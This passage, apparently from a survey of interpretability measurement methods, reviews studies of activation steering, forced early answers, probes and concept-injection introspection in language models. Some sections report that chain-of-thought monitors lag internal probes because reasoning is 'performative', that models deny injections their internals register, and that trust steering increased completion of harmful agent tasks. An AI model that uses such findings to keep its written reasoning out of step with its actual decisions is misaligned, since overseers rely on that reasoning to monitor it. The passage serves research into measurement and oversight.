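D is the expected gain from gambling instead of taking the sure sum, τ is the model's sensitivity to that gain, and b is its general inclination to gamble. With thinking off, D often hardly affected the models' choices. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble around D = 0, and the emotion vectors shifted its choices moderately. Tak and colleagues conclude that the same mechanisms that make models more rational also make them more sensitive to emotional steering, and that for many tasks steering is largely cosmetic without thinking.

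Such comparisons are hard to express as one number because the same change in b affects choices differently depending on how steep the curve is. Suppose fear lowers b from 0 to −1 in both modes. If the curve is completely flat without reasoning (τ = 0), the share of gambles falls from 50% to 27% at all stakes. If the curve is steep with reasoning (τ = 2 per dollar), choices change only when the two options are within a dollar or two of each other. A study that averaged over a wide range of stakes would then find a large effect without reasoning and almost none with it, although b fell by the same amount in both. Fitting the whole curve, as Tak and colleagues did, avoids that mistake.

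The reasoning texts show that the fear vector changes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, an unsteered Qwen3-8B reasoned about interest rates and answered "Indifferent". Told in the prompt to act afraid, it discussed how a frightened person would choose and took the $100. With the fear vector, it also chose the $100, but it wrote that it was shaking, lost track of whether it should name the better or the worse option, and repeated itself until the text broke off. In a table of choices, the prompted and steered runs would both count as greater impatience, although the steered run looks more like a breakdown than a preference.

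Because Tak and colleagues injected the vector at every token, these results cannot show whether the frightened text caused the choice or only accompanied it.

### When the model already reasons

Reasoning can also make an intervention look weaker. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), He, Xiong and colleagues turned reasoning on with an intervention. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features whose activity differed between prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning and prompts asking for a direct answer, and kept those that improved answers when strengthened. In the main test, they strengthened a single feature only while the model computed its first output token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math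 problems.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 92.8% |

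Steering raised accuracy by 25 to 66 points under the direct prompt and by at most 5 under the step-by-step prompt. A ceiling on accuracy explains only part of this difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 8.5 under the direct prompt and 1.4 under the step-by-step prompt, and Qwen3-4B had plenty of room to improve. He et al. suggest that the feature triggers reasoning, so strengthening it does little once the prompt has made the model reason.

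Output lengths support this. Under the direct prompt, steering increased Gemma 3 12B's average output from 5 tokens to 101. The steered model was no longer answering directly, despite the prompt, and the Qwen models reasoned even though their prompts contained a command not to. The large effect "without reasoning" therefore came mostly through reasoning text that the intervention produced, which classifying the runs by their prompts alone would miss.

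One exception to the small gains is consistent with the same explanation. On a logic task, Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 59.6% with a direct prompt but only 50.0% with the step-by-step prompt. Steering raised the step-by-step accuracy to 80.8%. The step-by-step prompt may not have fully triggered the kind of reasoning the task needed.

A feature may be important during reasoning even if strengthening it has little effect. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B at every step, its accuracy on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, though its outputs became slightly longer. Strengthening and suppressing features are different tests, and here they also involved different numbers of features and tokens.

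On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, step-by-step prompting greatly lowered accuracy for five of the six models and somewhat lowered it for the other. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends only weakly on multi-step reasoning, but many outputs may have been cut off before they reached an answer. Qwen3-4B's reasoned outputs averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens, and its accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. If many outputs were cut off, the scores are weak evidence of how reasoning or steering affects accuracy on these questions.

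In the experiments on trust, reasoning reduced an unwanted side effect of steering, but the intended effect persisted. Lasnier and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-9B against trust on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful multi-step tasks with harmless versions. Strong steering lowered the score on the harmless tasks from 68.6 to 54.0 without thinking, and from 73.7 to 68.7 with thinking. Steering towards trust made the model carry out more of the harmful tasks in both modes.

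Lasnier and colleagues steered only the user's messages and the tool outputs, so the model wrote its reasoning without further steering. This may have helped it return to the task. In the tool-call experiment, by contrast, the vector acted on every reasoning token. But they also raised the limit on generated tokens from about 4,000 to 16,000 when they turned thinking on, and the extra room alone may let a model finish more tasks. The scores without thinking also have margins of error of 4 to 5 points, so the exact size of the protection is uncertain.

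### Recovery in mid-answer

A model can sometimes recover from activation steering while the steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering every generated token towards an unrelated subject. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

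Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies, and in 3.8% of all replies the last attempt was better than the first. The figure was below 1% for each of the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. Llama-3.3-70B is not trained to reason before it answers, so restarting and improving on the first attempt did not require a separate reasoning phase.

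The 3.8% covers only explicit restarts. A reply that drifts back to the topic without comment does not count, so the true recovery rate could be higher. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that looked for gradual recoveries, but it counted far more of them than human graders did, so they did not use it for their figures. The rate is also sensitive to the prompt. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%.

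McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the off-topic text could prompt recovery without steering. They took the off-topic openings of replies in which the steered model had later recovered, copied them into fresh runs without steering, and let the model continue. It corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of these runs, compared with 2% to 3% in a matched comparison under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded without steering, and about half with it. Steering therefore makes recovery rarer and less successful. Because reading the off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, there is no need to assume that the model detects the tampering with its activations.

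A second test examined what keeps the model on topic after a restart. For 447 recoveries, it compared steered continuations from three starting points. The continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected text, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. On-topic words account for 21.8 points of the 45.8-point gain, or roughly half. The rest could come from something specific in the correction, such as an explicit rejection of the wrong subject, or from a change in the model's internal processing.

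Scoring the opening words would count every one of these replies as a steering success, while scoring only the final attempt would count many as failures. At 3.8%, the difference hardly affects an average. It could matter much more in models trained to reconsider their reasoning, but these experiments did not include any.

### Forced answers partway through

Measuring only with reasoning on or off gives a researcher two readings, which don't show how the answer develops between them. A forced answer gives a reading at any point in the reasoning. The researcher cuts the reasoning short, adds text that makes the model answer immediately, and records the answer. Cutting before the first step is effectively the same as turning reasoning off.

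In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied this to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, using questions with four options. For DeepSeek-R1, they inserted a marker that closes the reasoning, then the start of a formatted answer, stopping just before the letter. They then converted the logits of the four letters into probabilities that sum to one.

They compared the forced answers with two other readings of the same unfinished reasoning. One was a probe that predicted the model's final choice from the combined activations of all tokens so far. The other was a monitor, a second language model that predicted the final choice from the text and could reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear indication.

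On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, forced answers and the probe both matched the model's final choice well from the start, while the monitor did so only later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy changed than the accuracy of the other two. The difference in slope between forced answers and the monitor was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.334 and 0.185 for GPT-OSS. They call the reasoning on easy questions performative, since the model keeps deliberating in writing after its final answer can be read from its internals.

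Part of that gap comes from the rules for each readout. The forced answer has to be one of four letters, even where the model would otherwise have kept reasoning, but the monitor was instructed not to solve the question and to choose "N/A" when in doubt. A model that leaned slightly towards B would produce "B" under the first readout and "N/A" under the second. These rules cannot explain why the gap is so much smaller on GPQA, but they mean that the size of the gap does not directly measure how much the model conceals.

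It is also unclear whether a forced answer reveals a belief or creates one. The inserted text makes the model compute something it would not otherwise have computed at that point. If the question is easy enough to answer without reasoning, the forced answer will be right from the first step, whether or not the model had settled on it before the interruption.

The best evidence that this readout reveals something is that it agrees with the probe, which adds no text and reads the activations of the undisturbed run. An identical probe trained on random labels performed near chance, so the probe was probably not working out the answers itself. On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence in its prediction stayed at or above 90% throughout the reasoning. However, a probe trained to predict the final choice shows only that the choice is predictable, not that the model has already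 made it.

Smaller models provide evidence that forcing can create an answer. Boppana and colleagues ran the same test on versions of Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe became more accurate. A readout of a stable belief should not get worse as the model approaches its conclusion. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interrupted models relied too heavily on whatever they were working on when stopped and produced a plausible answer instead of the one they believed. For instance, a model stopped while examining option C might name C. The abrupt ending is also unlike anything these models would normally write.

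Someone who only wants to save computation can use an early answer without knowing whether the model believed it. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens.

The timing of a forced answer matters more in a study of an intervention, because even a genuine early belief can change. On one question about Python, the probe's confidence in an answer based on the old version of the language rose to 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. An answer forced at step 30 would probably have matched the model's leaning at the time but not its final choice. In a steered run, an answer forced that early would likewise measure the effect of steering before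 the remaining reasoning could amplify or undo it.

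## Asking a model whether its activations were altered

In concept injection, a researcher adds a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Several studies have made nearly the same intervention but measured the result differently. They graded the model's free reply, read the logits of "yes" and "no", used the logit lens, or had the model choose from a list of sentences or concepts.

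### Free replies from Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) computed a vector for each of 50 random words. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the main prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations, starting just before that question and continuing to the end of the reply.

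Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. For example, one reply began by denying any injection, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then changed its answer to yes. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without injection, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

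A looser scoring rule would have given a different result. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without injection and 42% of trials with it. Counting affirmative answers gives an effect of 22 points, but only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept. The model also denied an injection that had clearly affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This reply counts as a failure under the judge's rules.

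### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026). They injected concepts into a sentence, asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there, and measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". Without injection, the difference was −3.96. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised it by 3.19 on average. Counting every rise above the baseline as a detection gives an accuracy of 97.3% at this setting.

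They then made the same injections and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same setting, the logit difference rose by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. The correction is to subtract one shift from the other:

net signal = shift on the detection question − shift on the control questions

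Here the difference is 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03, and the average over all settings was −0.01. The apparent detection was a general push towards "yes". This push was also too weak to change the typical answer, since a rise of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves "NO" ahead by 0.77.

The correction works on the logit scale, but it can fail if a researcher counts answers or subtracts probabilities. In this invented example, an injection adds 3 to the logit difference for every question.

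| Question | Logit difference | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4.4 to −1.4 | 1.2% to 19.8% |
| Can humans breathe underwater? | −10 to −7 | 0.005% to 0.09% |

The detection question and the control gain equally in logits, so the net signal is zero. The detection question appears to gain 18.5 points more than the control in probability only because it started closer to "yes".

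Lindsey also asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions under injection and found no increase in affirmative answers. But Lindsey counted answers, and the model in the example would give a similar pattern, with about 20% detection, hardly any false positives, and no visible change on the control questions. After saying yes, it could name the concept just because the injected vector makes that word more likely. To rule this out, the control must include at least some questions to which the model, before injection, is about as close to answering "yes" as it is to the detection question.

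Evidence from an open model suggests that a general push toward "yes" is not the whole explanation. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if detection depended on one direction that promotes "yes", two opposite vectors could not both trigger it. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B often detected and injected the difference between their vectors and, separately, its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. They acknowledge that a single direction still explains a substantial part of why the model detects some concepts more often than others.

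Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama two tasks that it could not solve through a general bias towards answering "yes". When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected concepts into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both figures come from the best of many settings, and accuracy fell to chance when they injected in later layers. The researchers began the model's reply to the ten-sentence task with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so this task measures whether the model can locate an injection when its presence is already given.

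Several other models can also locate an injection. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested six Llama and Gemma models, and all but the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters, did better than chance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports above-chance accuracy in three models whether the answer options were digits, letters or words, so the result does not depend on one set of answer tokens.

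However, a model may be able to locate an injection without any general ability to inspect its own computation. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a probe to identify which of nine sentences had received a strong injection. In a 32-billion-parameter model with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Even without training, then, the architecture carries a trace of the injection to the position where the answer will appear, and a trained model may have learned to use that trace.

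### A signal that fades before the answer

In the Claude experiment, the injection continued while the model replied. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed a fixed first exchange, then stopped the injection before asking about it. Traces of the injection could remain because a language model stores some results of its attention computations for earlier tokens and reuses them. The model could not infer the answer from unusual wording, because the text was the same in every trial, and there was no ongoing disturbance to react to.

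Pearson-Vogel and colleagues began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word. In one condition, the prompt also contained a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table shows averages over nine concepts. The last column converts these averages to logits, so it is approximate.

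| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Approximate shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.4 |
| Explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% | +4.4 |

The default shift is also much smaller in logits, so measuring probability near zero does not fully explain why the default effect is tiny. The document changed how strongly the answer depended on the injection, and rescoring the default answers would not have revealed this effect of elicitation.

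Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did find a signal in the default condition with a different readout, the logit lens, which they used to follow the probability of "yes" through the network. The difference between trials with and without injection appeared around layer 48 and peaked near layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% under injection. The difference then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar across prompts, including those for which the final answer was almost always "no".

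They also asked the model which concept they had injected. They gave it the options in a numbered list, reshuffled the list between trials, and read the probabilities of the numbers at layer 62. Mutual information measures how much these choices reveal about the injected concept, from 0 bits if they reveal nothing to 3.17 bits if they always identify the injected concept from the nine options. It was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, so the model carried some information about the concept even when its final answer gave almost no sign of an injection.

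The 1.05 bits are spread unevenly across the concepts. With the document, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was the injected concept and "truth" in 95.6%, but these two also attracted about three quarters of all choices. "Love" was a clearer success in relative terms, since the model chose it 38.9% of the time when it was the injected concept and 4.8% of the time on average. The model almost never chose "cats" or "bread". The researchers removed the option "no injection" and rescaled the other probabilities, so these figures show which concept the model favored if it had to choose one.

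### Awkward controls and contrary models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used four kinds of question to check whether injection pushed the model towards "yes". On questions with obvious answers, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, but these are weak controls because their probabilities start near 0% or 100%. Debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more informative because their probabilities started at about 50% on average. These shifted by at most 8.0 percentage points, whereas a uniform push of 4.4 logits would raise a probability from 50% to almost 99%.

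The results for the fourth kind, questions that people often get wrong, are harder to dismiss. On questions such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. That is less than the 39.1-point shift on the detection question with the explanatory document, but in several other conditions the shift was larger on these questions than on the detection question. Injection may change answers that the model is unsure of, and its answer about its own activations could well be one of them.

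The effect of the document also depends on how the researcher asks the question. Across 24 prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" with injection and the probability of "no" without it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored highest, at 84%, when asked after a passage of meaningless Latin filler whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer "yes" to that question because the concept is active, without detecting that it was injected. Accuracy was similar when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as a change to the model's weights.

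In Llama-3.3-70B, the document had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then said yes in 97% of trials without injection. An accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said yes in about 73% of trials with injection, so its answers still depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction. One possible reason for the false positives is that the prompt stated in every trial that a concept had been injected, and a model persuaded that it can introspect may agree. In Qwen2.5-72B, the document raised accuracy from 55% to 88.6%. A study that tested only one of these models, with only one prompt, could have reached very different conclusions about whether explanation helps, depending on the model and prompt it used.

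### Detecting without naming

Lindsey's judge required a model both to claim it detected a thought and to name the thought's content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored the two separately. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and had a judge model grade the free-form replies. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of trials and Llama in 31.7%. The rate of correct naming never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama at any layer, even though the judge was told to be very lenient about related words. Neither model claimed to detect a thought in the trials without injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

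These rates are not directly comparable with the 20% for Opus 4.1, where success required correct naming and incoherent replies counted as failures. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies from the total, and at some settings most replies were incoherent.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of 4,733 wrong names from Qwen, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it almost as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in a reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that continued steering then sometimes causes the right word to appear in the reply.

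The 1.05 bits from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B may not contradict this, because the tasks differ. A weak trace of "love" may be enough for the model to favor it over eight listed alternatives but not to write it instead of "apple" in free text. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that a lasting effect of the injected concept is not the same as recognition of it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit.

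Even a model's claim to detect something depends on what it is asked. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at many layers, a steered model was about as likely to report an injection in another model, about which it had no evidence, as in itself. At one of the better settings, steered Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected real injections more often than it made either of these claims, so a readiness to affirm odd claims explains only part of its detection rate.

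In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers interpreted a large gap in detection rates between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of "direct access". They withdrew that interpretation after a further test showed that the gap came largely from the prompt format. The question about another model came in a long prompt with a transcript, and when they put the question about the model itself into the same format, its detection rate also fell.

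Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to detect real injections, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added "manipulated through the text" as a third possible answer, the models still failed to tell the two apart. Their reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to something odd.

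### What holds under more than one readout

The rate at which models detect injections is the least stable of these findings, since it varies with the question, what counts as a success and how incoherent replies are handled. Even in the same trials, two measures of the same model's responses can give different results. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had been altered, and their yes-or-no answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower when Ferrara had intervened, and separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

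The evidence more broadly supports a modest conclusion, that an injection can leave information that reaches the place where the answer forms, and that a model can use some of it. The choice of sentence, the choice of concept and the confidence score all support this, and a general push towards "yes" explains none of them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the late fading in all three of their models, and Lederman and Mahowald found it in both of theirs. The stronger conclusion, that models recognize tampering as tampering and can identify its content, fails when the researcher asks the model to name the concept freely or adds an unusual prompt as a comparison.

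### Whether a middle-layer "yes" is a report

The logit-lens signal is arguably a report, because it is expressed in the model's own vocabulary, appears in response to the question, and needs no probe trained on correct answers. It also passes a version of the yes-bias control. In trials where the model coherently denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its value without injection. (An appendix to the paper gives much larger ratios.) On unrelated questions, injection left the ratio at or below its normal value in most layers.

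But the middle-layer signal is more accurately described as evidence that the model has information it does not report. When a person asks the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about an injection, it answers "no". The last layers are part of the model too, and the logit lens reads the computation before they have finished it, so what the model favors at that stage may not be its answer. In the experiments on answer letters, for example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B favored "A" in its early layers before settling on other options.

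The lens alone cannot show whether the last layers suppress a report or correct a premature guess. Macar and colleagues have the best evidence for suppression. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features that promote "no" by default and become less active when an injection disturbs earlier layers. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Without training to deny having internal states, the model might have reported many more of the injections. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because adding a "yes" direction to a vision-language model under a prompt adapted from Lindsey's increased claims of detection but did not restore the model's ability to name the concept.

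## Comparing a trained probe with the model's own answer

Most reported gaps between a model's internals and its behavior come from comparing the model's answer with a probe. The probe has its own training and threshold, and it can use any direction in the activations, while the model has to answer through its fixed unembedding matrix. Studies also often score the probe by how well it ranks cases, but count the model's answer as right only if its score falls on the correct side of a fixed threshold.

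### Perfect ranking, no hazards caught

Suppose a model is asked whether a patient's message describes a hazard, much as in the clinical triage study mentioned earlier. Each message's score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Half of the messages describe a hazard, and each of these scores −1. The other half are harmless, and each scores −3.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC of the model's score | 1.0 |
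| Hazards caught with the threshold at 0 | 0% |
| Accuracy with the threshold at 0 | 50% |
| Accuracy with the threshold at −2 | 100% |

The model's scores rank the messages perfectly, with every hazard above every harmless message, but all the scores are below 0, so the model always answers "No". If a study compared a probe's AUROC of 0.95 with the 0% of hazards the model caught, it would report a gap of 95 points, although the model's scores rank the messages better than the probe does. The two figures are also on different scales, since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0.

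A fairer study reports AUROC for both the probe and the model's answer, or fits a threshold for both. *LLM Microscope* (2025) compares classifiers trained on models' internals with scores that the models give when prompted. It tries every whole-number threshold from 0 to 100 on the prompted scores and reports the best accuracy. Villuri and colleagues used a stricter method in their logic task, fitting the new threshold on 29 of 30 logical structures, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for each structure.

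A probe may add little when the model's output is already well calibrated, as in their 4-billion-parameter model. The probe's AUROC was only 0.010 higher than that of the model's own margin, though the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The model answered 82 of the 1,200 trials incorrectly, and the probe got 52 of those (63.4%) right. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, or 60 errors, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model answered correctly. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have fixed a net 22 trials.

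### What a probe can learn by itself

Fitting a threshold does nothing about the probe's training. A probe has thousands of weights and a set of labeled examples, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of reading a result that the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because nothing in the language connects the words to these labels, the probe can only memorize them. The measure of interest is then

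selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks, at similar accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task therefore just memorizes each word's label, which may tell us little about probes for real grammar.

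A control is more useful if it tests for a shortcut that the probe could plausibly take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought would succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers compared these probes with controls trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. In both models tested, a Llama and a Qwen, the real probes' AUROC exceeded the controls' by more than 0.26 on average, so the real probes had learned more than position.

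Another check is to train the same kind of classifier on what the prompt states. This would also help interpret the probes that predicted tool calls before any reasoning. But neither check makes the probe comparable with the model's answer, because even a highly selective probe benefits from training that the model's answer does not.

### Ranking the answers to one question

The most careful like-for-like comparison comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

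K = share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher

They then compute K for different scores and say the model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. K depends only on how each score ranks the answers, so a badly placed threshold can't lower it for either kind of score.

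K resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question. AUROC usually pools answers to all questions, so a score that only reflects how easy each question is can get a high AUROC. It would rate every answer to an easy question high, where most answers are right, and every answer to a hard question low. Such a score can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so it would not do well on K.

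The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the correct answer from the dataset if the model had not produced it. A separate language model judged which answers were correct. One question was who produces the Volvo B58, a bus, although "B58" is also a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma.

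| Score | How it works | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Multiplies the token probabilities | 3 of 8 |
| Length-adjusted probability | Takes their geometric mean | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | Asks the model whether the answer is correct and reads the probability that it agrees | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Applies a linear classifier to the activations for the question and answer | 8 of 8 |

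The probe had a higher K than the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher, which would be the case if it were 0.70 instead of 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, so the gap would have looked larger without it, especially in Llama.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no other phrasing of the correct answer appeared in the samples and that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a 0.3% chance per sample would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these answers probably have a lower chance than that.

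This knowledge is hard to use. Greedy decoding had an accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. Accuracy with the probe reached 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, but that requires already knowing the correct answers.

The comparison is still unequal because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 labeled questions of the same four types and chose its layer using about 200 more, while the output scores involved no training. The probe's correct training examples were all greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The probe may have learned in part to recognize odd text, which would help it rank the clean names from the dataset above sampled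 mistakes.

Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but they tested only three. They also did not look for the best possible probe, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%. A classifier trained on the output probabilities, with the same labels as the probe, would be a useful addition.

### A bad decision rule or unread information

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, include a trained reader of the output. They played recordings by actors to five models of 6 to 10 billion parameters and asked whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, with the options lettered A to D. The recordings came from two collections, CREMA-D and VESUS. Peng and Nuchged measured accuracy at several points on the way to the same answer token, always on speakers that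 the trained readers had not heard, and split the gap into two main parts:

decision-rule gap = accuracy of a trained linear rule on the four option logits − accuracy of picking the highest of them

readout-coverage gap = accuracy of a linear probe on the final vector − accuracy of the trained rule on the logits

A third part, the difference between the highest option logit and the answer the model actually gave, was practically zero.

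| Model and recordings | Model's answer | Trained rule on logits | Probe on final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of all ten combinations | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |

On average, the decision rule accounts for about 10 of the 28 points between the model's answer and the probe, and readout coverage accounts for the other 18, but the split varies widely from case to case. Applying a better rule to the same four logits recovers most of Qwen2-Audio's loss on CREMA-D, whereas Phi-4-MM's logits contain little information that any rule could use.

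Adjusting the model's logits can close part of the decision-rule gap without labels. Peng and Nuchged averaged each option's probability over all the recordings, then lowered the logits of options the model favored overall and raised the others. This is reasonable here because the four emotions were almost equally common. The model's own answers improved in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, closing 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap.

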